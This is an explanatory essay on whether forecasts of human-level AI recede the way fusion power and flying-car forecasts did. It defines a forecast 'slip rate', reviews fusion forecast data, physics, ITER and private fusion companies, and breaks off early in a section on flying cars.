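# Fusion power, flying cars and AI: the "always twenty years away" comparison

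## What does it mean to say that AI is always twenty years away?

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do almost every cognitive task at least as well as people. People have expected it since the first computers appeared in the 1940s, and it has a reputation for staying out of reach. Skeptics therefore compare it to fusion power (electricity from the kind of nuclear reaction that heats the sun) and flying cars, which enthusiasts promised within a few decades and which were still some way off decades later. These are receding technologies, meaning that their forecast arrival dates keep moving later. If human-level AI is another, a forecast that puts it a few years away deserves about as much trust as the old forecasts of cheap fusion.

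The comparison borrows a joke that fusion researchers have heard for decades. The earliest printed example in Barry Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* is from 1990. The physicist Robert Park told BusinessWeek that people had been putting fusion 30 years away, "and always will be", except that it now seemed to be 60. Popik traces the form of the joke to an older saying about Brazil, the country of the future.

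In October 2026, the economist John Quiggin applied the joke to AI in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed*, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The comparison appears only in the subtitle. Below it, Quiggin reprinted his 2005 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose argument doesn't involve fusion. The review starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Quiggin saw two possible outcomes. Computers might do mostly what they already did, faster and at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy carried on as before. Or digital technology might take over one sector after another, and each would then grow at the pace of computing. This had already happened in communications around 1990, when the rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70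 percent.

Quiggin argues that which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, meaning how strongly use responds when the price falls. Computing's share of the economy grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. At the end of the original text, *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, Quiggin (2005) was unconvinced that the transformation was near, but he would not rule out very fast growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for. His latest statement, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* from late November 2026, is no firmer and is much milder than the subtitle. Quiggin (2026) called the less dramatic outcome, in which AI transforms fields such as coding and mathematics and leaves others largely alone, "a bit more plausible", and added that no one can tell for sure.

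*Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, a short blog post by Tim Chambers (June 2026), is blunter, predicting that AGI will be like nuclear fusion, always five to ten years off. Chambers supports this with two passages from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. One, on the lack of an agreed definition of AGI, helps his case. The other fits it badly, because it describes forecasts that have so far shortened as AI improved, with the heads of the major laboratories now expecting AGI within a few years.

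Both men were writing while headlines made very different claims. In September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI was already here (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). In November Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts think superintelligent AI may come as soon as next year. So within a few months readers could learn that advanced AI had arrived, was about a year away, and was twenty years away. Some of that is real disagreement, and some of it comes from people using the same few words for different events.

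### The terms

Even "human-level" has several meanings. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, cites surveys that asked about a machine able to carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote that definition as evidence that the term has no precise meaning and that each definition mostly suits the people who offer it. Whatever the motives, matching a typical worker and outperforming humans are different achievements that could come years apart.

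An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI systems improve AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be superintelligence, which the expert poll *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, tentatively describes as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

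The technological singularity is the transformation of society that believers expect an intelligence explosion to cause. Quiggin's review traces the word to conversations between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, and credits the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, and later Kurzweil, with popularizing it. Bostrom avoids the word because people have used it in so many senses. Vinge predicted that the singularity would happen between 2005 and 2030, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). That period hasn't ended, so it is too early to say his prediction was wrong.

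These events need not happen at the same time. AI could reach human level and then improve slowly, or improve itself quickly while factories, laws and habits change at their usual speed. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) similarly separates three claims made by people who expect all this soon: AI will automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Williams points out that each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed. A person can accept the direction and doubt the speed, and many skeptics probably do.

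A reference class is a group of past cases that someone judges similar enough to a new case to predict its outcome. People who make the fusion comparison put human-level AI in a class with fusion power and flying cars, and so predict that it will also be late. That prediction is justified only if those are the right cases, which people dispute.

### Three claims in one joke

A person who says that AI is always twenty years away may mean that forecasts of its date are worthless, that AI will come much later than people forecast, or that some barrier nobody has yet seen may keep it from coming at all. These claims need quite different evidence, but it is easy to argue for one and then conclude another.

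To show that the forecasts are worthless, a skeptic has to show that their dates carry no information about the technology. One way is to compare many old forecasts with what happened. Another is to find a reason for the dates that is unrelated to the state of research, as Bostrom does. He calls two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, because it is near enough to get attention but far enough off that a string of breakthroughs, only vaguely imaginable today, might have happened by then. It is also roughly what remains of a typical forecaster's career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong. Shorter forecasts are riskier because readers can check them against existing technology. Bostrom notes that most technologies that will matter greatly in five or ten years are already in limited use, and that those that will reshape the world in under fifteen probably exist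 as laboratory prototypes. His explanation therefore fits Quiggin's twenty years much better than Chambers's five to ten.

But if these forecasts are worthless, AI could arrive earlier than predicted as easily as later. For example, Bostrom wrote in his book that if programs that play the board game Go kept improving at the same rate, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player in 2017, three years after the book came out.

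The claim that AI will come late assumes more about the forecasts, since it treats them as informative but biased. A clock that loses ten minutes every hour is still useful to someone who knows that it does. To support this claim, a skeptic needs to show that forecasts of the same event have been wrong by a steady amount in one direction over a long period, and give some reason to expect the error to continue. The skeptic can then make a prediction by extending the current forecast by a known amount.

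Missed dates, however many there are, are weak evidence that some barrier makes AI impossible. Sammons (2026), a recent example of the barrier position, argues in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming* that AI covers only a thin slice of what people call intelligence, and that AGI is therefore not coming "any time soon, if ever". This is at least the right kind of argument, because it concerns the obstacle itself, though the phrase leaves open whether he means late or never. Bostrom points out that past overprediction does not imply that AI is impossible. The pioneers underestimated the difficulty, but their mistake doesn't show how much difficulty remains. A long run of missed dates counts heavily against the problem being easy, but does little to show whether it is hard or impossible, because a hard problem also produces missed dates until it is solved. To tell those two apart,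 one has to look at the technology, for example at whether a physical law or a floor on costs stands in the way, or whether performance has stopped improving despite more effort.

The three claims also conflict with each other. Moving a forecast's date later can't correct it if the forecast is worthless, and forecasts can't be too early if AI will never arrive, because there is no true date to compare them with.

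### The slip rate

A simple measure helps distinguish the claims. Let D be the arrival date, the year in which a forecaster expects a stated milestone, and let R be the remaining time, D minus the year of the forecast. The slip rate s is the number of years D moves later per calendar year. If a forecaster expects a technology in 2020 when asked in 2000, and in 2025 when asked in 2010, the date has moved five years in ten, so the slip rate is 0.5.

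If s stays constant, the true wait follows in two steps. Over one year the calendar advances by 1 and the arrival date by s, so the remaining time shrinks by 1 − s. A remaining time of R that shrinks by 1 − s each year runs out after

R / (1 − s) years,

provided that s is below 1. The table applies this to a forecast of 20 years.

| Slip rate s | Change in remaining time, per year | True wait when the forecast is 20 years |
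|---|---|---|
| −1 | shrinks by 2 years | 10 years |
| 0 | shrinks by 1 year | 20 years |
| 0.5 | shrinks by half a year | 40 years |
| 0.8 | shrinks by about 10 weeks | 100 years |
| 1 | no change | never arrives |
| 2 | grows by 1 year | never arrives |

In the row for 0.5, the technology is 20 years away in 2000, 15 in 2010, 10 in 2020 and 5 in 2030, and it arrives in 2040. Someone who looked in 2020, the year it was originally promised, would see a missed date and a new promise, and might well repeat the fusion joke, although the technology was exactly halfway there. A missed date shows only that s was above zero. The joke is accurate only if s is 1, in which case the technology never arrives.

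In 2014, Bostrom asserted the strong version for AI. He writes that people in the 1940s often expected machines with general human intelligence in about twenty years, and that the expected date has since been receding "at a rate of one year per year", which means s = 1. His claim still has to be checked against forecasts collected over the decades, including those made since 2014.

The formula can wrongly imply that a technology will never arrive. It assumes that forecasters converge on the truth, so that the technology arrives when the predicted remaining time reaches zero. With s = 1, that time never reaches zero. Yet forecasters who know very little could repeat "twenty years" every year until the technology arrived. We would therefore expect a slip rate of 1 for an impossible technology, but also for a possible one that nobody knows how to predict.

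It also assumes that the slip rate, s, is constant. One of the later tellings Popik collected is a 2006 newsgroup post. Its writer objected that fusion had been 40 years away thirty years earlier and was now only 25, so by the end of the 23rd century it would be about a fortnight away. The forecast arrival date had therefore moved from 2016 to 2031 in thirty years, a slip rate of 0.5. If s stayed at 0.5, the remaining 25 years would take 50, and fusion would arrive in 2056. The joke about the 23rd century works only if s rises toward 1, so that each stretch of time brings less progress than the one before. Two forecasts aren't enough to show whether s is constant or rising.

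Fusion has a worse reputation among some of its own researchers than the joke suggests. In *Fusion power's future*, a letter to the magazine Physics Today, Peter Turchi (2022) looked back on 60 years in plasma physics, the study of the hot ionized gas in which fusion takes place. Turchi recalled that the predicted wait for a reactor kept matching the age of the research programs, at 10 years in their tenth year, 20 in their twentieth and 30 in their thirtieth. If the remaining time after N years of research is also N years, the predicted arrival date is 2N years after the start. Each year of research then makes the predicted date two years later, so s = 2. Entering this in the formula gives N / (1 − 2), or −N. The result is negative because the predicted date moves later faster than time passes, and the two last coincided N years ago, when the work began.

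Turchi was recalling briefings, and people remember broken promises best, so dated forecasts are better evidence on fusion. His figure for 2022, that a commercially viable reactor could be more than 50 years away, gives a slightly lower rate. If the programs began around 1955, the predicted date moved from 1975 to at least 2072 in the 57 years between 1965 and 2022, which makes s about 1.7 or more.

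A slip rate can also be negative, which means that the forecast date is moving closer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an example in which the forecaster and the milestone stay the same. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for software work. In three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it, the date by which he thought arrival as likely as not, moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. That is a slip rate of roughly −5. If that rate continued, the milestone would arrive in about four months instead of a little over two years, but Kokotajlo was not predicting that. A slip rate measured over one quarter reflects a single change of mind, and it takes years of forecasts to get a rate worth extrapolating.

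### How a slip rate can mislead

Even over decades, s can come out wrong because different people are answering. The surveys in Bostrom's book put the same question to four groups. The median year by which human-level AI was 50 percent likely was 2040 among participants in a conference on artificial general intelligence and 2050 among a group of the most-cited AI researchers. For 90 percent likelihood, the medians ranged from 2065 among the conference participants to 2093 among members of the Greek AI association. If a journalist had polled the conference one year and the most-cited researchers the next, the 50 percent date would seem to have slipped ten years in one, although nobody had changed their mind. The same thing happens more slowly when enthusiasts make most of the forecasts in one decade and cautious academics in the next. Following the same people, or at least asking the same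 kind of people in the same way, avoids this problem.

Milestones can also drift in either direction. Bostrom quotes a dictum of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, that once something works people stop calling it AI. This happened with proving theorems and solving equations by machine. If the target moves further away whenever researchers hit it, AI will never arrive, whatever the machines can do. Huang's announcements are an example of the opposite. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he declared AGI achieved in March 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and again in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. As that title suggests, Nvidia profits from the excitement. A loose enough definition reduces the remaining time to zero without anyone having to build anything new.

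Careful forecasters have this problem too, since they track several milestones at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists some of the things people mean by AI timelines: the time until a system has certain abilities, until it has some effect on the physical world, until AI has taken over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the course of events, and until everyone is dead. A forecaster could reasonably give a different year for each. The AI Futures Project's November update concerns a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI good enough that a company would choose it over the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the forecasters on the team now think it will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. That date has moved much earlier, but comparing April's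 date for automated coding with November's date for automated research would not show by how much, because they are different milestones. Quiggin's "superhuman AI" and Chambers's "AGI" also differ from each other.

The last trap is in choosing which technologies to compare. Turchi's letter mentions that people used to joke that electric rocket propulsion, which pushes a spacecraft with electrically accelerated particles, was always 30 years away too. Hundreds of spacecraft now use it. Turchi partly credits frequent tests with a short turnaround, which the cost and size of useful fusion experiments may rule out. Hardly anyone tells the joke about electric propulsion now, because a technology drops off the list of failures once it arrives. Suppose that in 1970 ten technologies had a reputation for being always thirty years away, and that six have since arrived. A skeptic who draws up a list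 from the jokes people still tell will find only the other four and conclude that technologies of this kind never arrive. A fair comparison would start with all ten from 1970 and check what became of each.

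## Has fusion power really stayed thirty years away, and why?

Anyone can check the fusion joke against past predictions. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that estimated how many years away fusion was. They searched academic databases for phrases such as "years away", read the results by hand, and sorted the estimates by whether they referred to a demonstration plant (the first to send fusion power to the grid) or the first commercial plant. Where a publication gave a range, they used the midpoint.

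Takeda and colleagues conclude that fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 years away twenty years ago, 27.8 ten years ago, and 17.8 at the time of writing. These figures are the values at 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022 of a curve they fitted to the demonstration-plant forecasts, not averages of the forecasts. The table shows the arrival dates and slip rates calculated from them.

| Year | Remaining time (years) | Arrival date | Slip rate over the previous decade |
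|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | 0 |

On these figures, the predicted date for fusion power moved back almost two years for every year that passed in the 1990s, much as Turchi remembered it doing in earlier decades. In the 2000s it moved back about one year per year, which matches the joke, and in the 2010s it stopped moving.

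The evidence for this is thin, especially for the early years. The list has only one demonstration-plant forecast from before 2000, a 1989 remark from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away", and the slip rate of 1.9 depends heavily on it. The curve is also a parabola, which is unreliable outside the range of the data. Extended in both directions, it puts fusion zero years away in 1981 and again in about 2031.

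Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines. According to their table of results, the remaining time fell by 0.25 years per year for a demonstration plant and by 0.43 for a commercial one, which makes the slip rates 0.75 and 0.57. (Their text swaps the two slopes in one sentence but gives them correctly in the next.) Slopes of this size would turn up by chance about one time in five or six even if the true slip rate were 1, so the lines can't rule out the joke that fusion is always thirty years away. The lines also reach zero in about 2105 for the demonstration plant and about 2100 for the commercial one, which is odd because the demonstration plant is meant to prove that the commercial one works.

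The curves fit the data significantly better than the lines, so expectations probably did worsen and then recover, with the gloomiest point in 2001 for commercial plants (53 years away) and in 2006 for demonstration plants (29 years). But one set of forecasts gives 2031 with a parabola and 2105 with a line, so these fits are no basis for predicting a date.

### What counts as a forecast

By a rough count, 11 of the 26 commercial forecasts in the list are versions of the joke that "fusion is always X years away". Takeda and colleagues included these on purpose, reasoning that a writer who repeats the joke can choose the number and will pick one that matches the mood of the time. That is a reasonable guess, but the number in these jokes is 50 between 1996 and 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018 on. Commercial fusion therefore appears to get closer partly because people changed how they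 told the joke.

The milestones and the kinds of forecaster also change over the course of the list. One 2020 entry counts a date for the first burning plasma, which is an experiment, as a date for a demonstration plant. Several of the latest entries are the targets of private companies, which need investors and hardly existed as a group at the start of the list.

The list does show that researchers were more cautious than their reputation suggests. In 1989 a committee under the physicist John Holdren predicted large-scale commercial use in 2015 at the earliest and probably in 2030 or later. A 1992 review estimated that it would take 40 or 50 years. Both forecasts could still prove right or too optimistic. Fewer than ten of the forecasts in the list have reached their predicted dates, and some of those only set a minimum, such as "at least 25 years". Most of the promises that made fusion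 notorious date from before 1986 and are not in the list.

Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, read similar data far more pessimistically. They take forecasts from 1986 to 2025 and plot the predicted arrival date of fusion against the year each forecast was made. The slope of a line through this plot is the slip rate, and the projected arrival is the point on the line where the two dates are equal. From their straight lines they infer that a conventional magnetic reactor "would not become available in the foreseeable future". They took the forecasts from other people's compilations, which may well overlap with the 45 publications, so their result is hardly independent.

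Takeda, Rafelski and Steinmetz all have something at stake. Takeda co-founded a fusion company, Kyoto Fusioneering, as he mentions in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, a collection of expert answers from May 2026. Rafelski and Steinmetz favor small laser-driven and other unconventional approaches, and accuse the big magnetic projects of holding these back. They mock decades of fusion predictions but also make their own, saying they would be surprised if no reactor outside the main international project were running before 2039.

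### The physics target

The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse often enough to be useful only above about 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, which loses energy quickly. In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson worked out what a reactor would need to make up for these losses.

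His argument balances the power heating the plasma against the power it loses. A cubic meter of plasma at temperature T, with n fuel nuclei, half of each kind, produces fusion power n²⟨σv⟩E/4, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature and E is the energy from one reaction. Only a fraction f of this power, one fifth for deuterium and tritium, heats the plasma. Neutrons carry away the rest. Outside heating adds power equal to the fusion power divided by the fusion gain Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into heating the fuel.

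On the other side, the plasma holds 3nT of heat and loses it over a confinement time τ, so the loss is 3nT/τ, plus radiation of n²C√T, where C is a constant. Setting gains equal to losses and rearranging gives

nTτ = 3T² / [(f + 1/Q)⟨σv⟩E/4 − C√T].

The triple product is density multiplied by temperature and confinement time. A higher gain, Q, requires a larger triple product. At ignition, 1/Q is zero and the plasma heats itself without outside help.

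Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, caution that the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time can mislead on its own. Designers can trade density against confinement time. Magnetic machines hold a thin plasma, sometimes for seconds, while lasers compress the fuel to a very high density for about a tenth of a billionth of a second. But neither density nor confinement time can make up for a temperature that is too low. In 2018 a machine at Sandia National Laboratories reached a triple product high enough for breakeven in a magnetic device, but its plasma was much too cold to break even.

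Wurzel and Hsu's tables trace magnetic fusion from its early days. All the machines below except ZETA are tokamaks, a type of doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber that Soviet physicists invented.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
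| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER, France | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

Between 1957 and 1995 the triple product rose almost 900,000-fold, doubling about every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law. The people who promised fusion in those decades were therefore seeing very fast progress, but their dates slipped because the starting point was so far below the target.

Progress then stopped, and no tokamak has beaten the 1995 figure. The record for gain in a magnetic machine dates from 1997, when the Joint European Torus (JET), in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a Q of about 0.63. JET's experiments in 2021 and 2023 released more energy in total, up to 69 megajoules in one shot, but at gains below 0.4, because its operators were practicing long pulses for ITER. So new records from magnetic machines can't explain why forecasts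 began to shorten after 2010. Takeda and colleagues point to progress in the big public programs and the arrival of private companies, though they admit that the companies may have benefited from the optimism more than they caused it.

### Ignition

The first controlled fusion experiment to pass scientific breakeven (Q = 1) used lasers. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in Livermore, California, fires laser beams into a small container, whose walls give off X-rays that crush a capsule of fuel. In 2013 its shots produced fusion energy equal to about 1 percent of the laser energy. A shot in August 2021 reached 69 percent. NIF passed breakeven in December 2022, when it released 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.0 megajoules of laser light, a Q of 1.5.

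The laboratory has since gone well beyond that. Wurzel and Hsu list a gain of 2.4 in February 2024 and 4.13 in April 2025, when 2.1 megajoules of light yielded 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy. Gains still vary a good deal among successful shots, and one in October 2023 reached only 1.26. Tammy Ma, the director of the laboratory's fusion institute, told Gizmodo that the laboratory had achieved ignition ten times by May 2026.

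All this came too late to influence most of the forecasts that Takeda and colleagues collected. It also matters for the joke, because breakeven was one of the goals that fusion researchers were always about to reach, and they reached it. A skeptic can fairly reply that people were waiting for electricity, not for breakeven itself.

### From a gain above 1 to a power plant

Q is the fusion energy released divided by the energy of the laser light that enters the chamber, so it leaves out the electricity needed to make that light. Suppose a future laser turns 10 percent of its electricity into light, many times better than NIF's, and a turbine turns 40 percent of the fusion heat into electricity. The plant could then power its own laser only if Q were at least 1 / (0.1 × 0.4), or 25. NIF's best shot, repeated ten times a second, would give 86 megawatts of heat and about 34 of electricity, while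 this laser would draw 210. To sell most of its electricity, the plant would need a Q well over 50.

Magnetic machines need a lower Q because their heating systems waste less energy. If the heating is 50 percent efficient and the turbine is the same, the plant generates enough electricity to run its heating at a Q of 5. The real threshold is higher because the plant must also power its pumps, refrigerators and magnets.

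A power plant would also need to fire about ten times a second, while NIF fires one to three times a day, according to Arianna Gleason of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in the Gizmodo piece. That is nearly 300,000 times NIF's highest rate, and each shot would need a new, almost perfect fuel capsule. Ma points out that NIF's purpose is national security research, and that its builders never meant it to be an efficient energy source.

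Neutrons are a problem for both approaches. They carry about 80 percent of the reaction's energy, so the plant has to absorb them to make any electricity. They also damage the surrounding structure and make parts of it radioactive. Gleason considers materials the biggest obstacle, from reactor walls to laser optics.

The fuel supply depends on the same neutrons. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years and is almost absent from nature. Rafelski and Steinmetz estimate that a plant delivering one gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year, or 440 grams a day. Three of the laboratories licensed to hold tritium, in Japan, Germany and Britain, can store a total of 190 grams, less than half a day's supply.

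A fusion plant would have to breed its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Some neutrons escape, and some tritium decays or gets lost, so Rafelski and Steinmetz put the requirement at at least 1.05 new tritium nuclei for each neutron. The extra neutrons have to come from other reactions, such as those between fast neutrons and the more common form of lithium. No one has bred and recycled tritium at anywhere near the rate a plant would need.

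Rafelski and Steinmetz accept that this is scientifically possible but think it may be harder than getting the plasma to burn. They prefer fuel that releases few or no neutrons, such as hydrogen with boron. That would remove much of the difficulty, but getting a net gain from any known reaction other than deuterium-tritium is inherently much harder, as a note on fusion hype from Harvard's Belfer Center explains.

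These problems help explain why dates kept slipping even as the physics improved. Takeda's view in 2026 is that the main obstacle has moved from plasma physics to making all the parts work together. A forecaster in 1975 who looked mainly at the triple product would have missed most of that work. Cost is another obstacle, and because nobody has built a fusion plant, nobody knows how fast later ones would get cheaper.

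### Was it a lack of money?

Many fusion researchers have a simpler explanation, which is too little funding. Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research center, argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that for much of the time governments funded fusion "at a sub-critical level". In his account, budgets followed the price of oil, surging after the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsing when prices fell in the late 1980s, after which the program stagnated for twenty years.

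People who hold this view most often cite a 1976 plan from the US Energy Research and Development Administration, which laid out five levels of spending. At the highest level that planners thought they could use well, a demonstration plant would be running by 1990. Slower programs would reach that point between 1993 and 2005. If funding stayed roughly level, the plant might never run. US fusion budgets rose for a few years and then fell, and by the 1990s they were below even the lowest of the five levels.

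The forecast dates assumed funding that Congress didn't provide. Budget cuts can easily produce the slip rates in the forecasts. Suppose fusion needs another $20 billion and gets $1 billion a year, so it is 20 years away. If Congress then halves the budget, ten years of work uses only $5 billion, and the remaining $15 billion will take another 30 years. The arrival date has moved back 20 years in ten, a slip rate of 2, without any scientific setback. The timing also fits, since expectations in the list of 45 publications were at their worst in the early 2000s, near the end of Paz-Soldan's lean period.

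But the plan was never tested, and the officials who wrote it ran the program that would have received the money. Its dates also assumed that each machine would perform roughly as its designers expected. That assumption looks risky, because TFTR, the American tokamak in the table above, was supposed to come close to breakeven but reached a gain of only 0.28.

NIF is the better counterexample because it had steady money from the nuclear weapons program. It began full operation in 2009, and its managers aimed for ignition by 2012. They missed that target by ten years because the capsules didn't implode as the computer models had predicted. According to the Belfer Center note, nearly seventy years of costly research worldwide had still not produced adequate performance, even in tokamaks.

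Low funding is partly a result of the delays it is supposed to explain, because governments are less willing to pay for a program that keeps missing its targets. It still probably accounts for much of the slippage between 1980 and 2005. But it seems unlikely that full funding would have delivered a plant in 1990. With more money, researchers would have reached the problems of materials and tritium sooner, but they would still have had to solve them.

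### ITER

ITER, under construction in southern France, is the large tokamak planned as the successor to JET and TFTR. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. ITER has been less constrained by money than any other fusion machine, but its schedule has still slipped badly.

| Schedule adopted | First plasma | Deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
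| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The date for running on real fusion fuel moved 12 years in 14, a slip rate of about 0.86. The date for first plasma slipped faster. When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected it in 2016. In 2024 it was again ten years away, a slip rate of exactly 1. That comparison is a little unfair because the milestone changed. The older schedules called for a brief test in a half-finished machine. The 2024 schedule dropped that test, and first plasma now begins a research campaign in a more complete machine.

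Most of the causes of ITER's delays were ordinary for a huge and unique construction project. Components arrived with the wrong dimensions, cooling pipes cracked, the pandemic closed factories, and seven members had to agree on everything. None of these problems came from unexpected plasma behavior. The delays still affect forecasts of fusion power, because ITER will generate no electricity and several members officially plan to follow it with a demonstration plant. Under a 2012 European roadmap, fusion was to supply electricity by 2050. By 2019, the plan was for a demonstration plant to start in the 2050s.

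ITER's slip rate by itself is a poor guide to how long the project will take. At a rate of 0.86, the 15 years that remained in 2024 would take about 105. At 0.5, the rate between the last two schedules, they would take 30. Recent progress suggests a lower rate than either. The reactor vessel consists of nine large modules, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that the sixth was in place almost six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that workers lowered the seventh into position on 25 and 26 November and that the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027. This is encouraging because assembly is where the project went wrong before, but most of the remaining schedule is for later stages.

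### The private companies in late 2026

Much of the current optimism is about companies that don't intend to wait for ITER. The largest is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018. Its tokamak, SPARC, uses new superconducting magnets whose much stronger field can hold a denser plasma, so the machine can be far smaller than ITER. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that SPARC is predicted to produce 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power, with a gain above 10.

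The company has raised $4 billion, which it says is about 30 percent of all the capital the fusion industry has ever raised. That implies a total of roughly $13 billion for the industry, most of it raised since 2020. This is a lot for fusion, though very little compared with investment in AI. If a shortage of money was the main obstacle, progress should speed up over the next decade.

SPARC is already late. In 2021 the company expected it to demonstrate net energy in 2025. Wurzel and Hsu, using the company's schedule from late 2024, list it for 2027, so the date slipped by two years in about three. In August 2026 the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said the machine was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The company still plans to deliver power to the grid in the early 2030s from ARC, a 400-megawatt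 plant in Virginia. If SPARC does start in 2027, the company will have perhaps five years to learn from it and build a power station that breeds tritium, which SPARC won't test at full scale.

Other companies have also missed dates. Takeda and colleagues list a 2021 forecast that General Fusion, a Canadian company, would start a demonstration machine in 2025. The machine did not start.

Helion Energy, near Seattle, said that its prototype, Polaris, could demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024, meaning that it would produce more electricity than it consumes. In September, Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company now speaks only of "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more electricity than it produces. Helion explains the change by saying that the industry had never defined net electricity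 well. Neuhauser counters that the term is in common use and that every fusion developer is aiming for net electricity.

Helion has also reworded its plans for Orion, the power plant it is building for Microsoft. Until this year, Helion predicted on its website that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. It now predicts "initial operations" in 2028, without defining them. A company official said over the summer that Orion would not reach its full 50 megawatts before 2029 or 2030. Some of that delay was already expected, because the earlier promise allowed time to build up to full power. The change from "electricity" to "operations" is more serious. Helion has kept the 2028 date, so its apparent slip rate is still zero, but Orion could now meet the target without selling any power.

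Investors still back Helion, which added $35 million to its latest funding round a week after Neuhauser's article, bringing the round to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). Some physicists are much less convinced. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably couldn't release enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel nuclei probably wouldn't stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's design requires. The company replies that it can recover electrical energy before the nuclei cool, and much more efficiently than older estimates allow. Measurements from Polaris could show who is right, but Helion publishes much less about its research than its competitors.

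## Why did flying cars not become ordinary transport?

Flying cars have worked since before the Second World War, but they never became a normal way to travel. Waldo Waterman flew his Arrowbile, a small airplane that could also drive on roads, in 1937. At least three more American designs flew in the 1940s, and the government certified two of them as airworthy. Fusion has not yet reached a comparable stage, since no company has ever sold electricity from it.

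In 1940 Henry Ford predicted that "a combination airplane and motorcar is coming". Like most people who made such predictions, he named no year, so it is hard to measure how far off the predictions were. By the late 1950s Ford's company, while publicizing a model of a flying car called the Volante, admitted that an aero-car in every garage was "still some time off". Companies with something to sell made more definite predictions.

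### Three cars that flew

The aircraft maker Convair first flew its ConvAirCar in July 1946. It was a two-seat car with a detachable wing and tail, which had their own engine. Convair planned to sell 160,000 of a larger version for about $1,500 each, with wings that owners could rent at the airport. In November 1947 a prototype of that version ran out of fuel and crashed, reportedly because the pilot had read the car's fuel gauge instead of the aircraft's. Convair rebuilt the prototype and flew it again, but by then it had lost interest in the project. It had built three vehicles in all.

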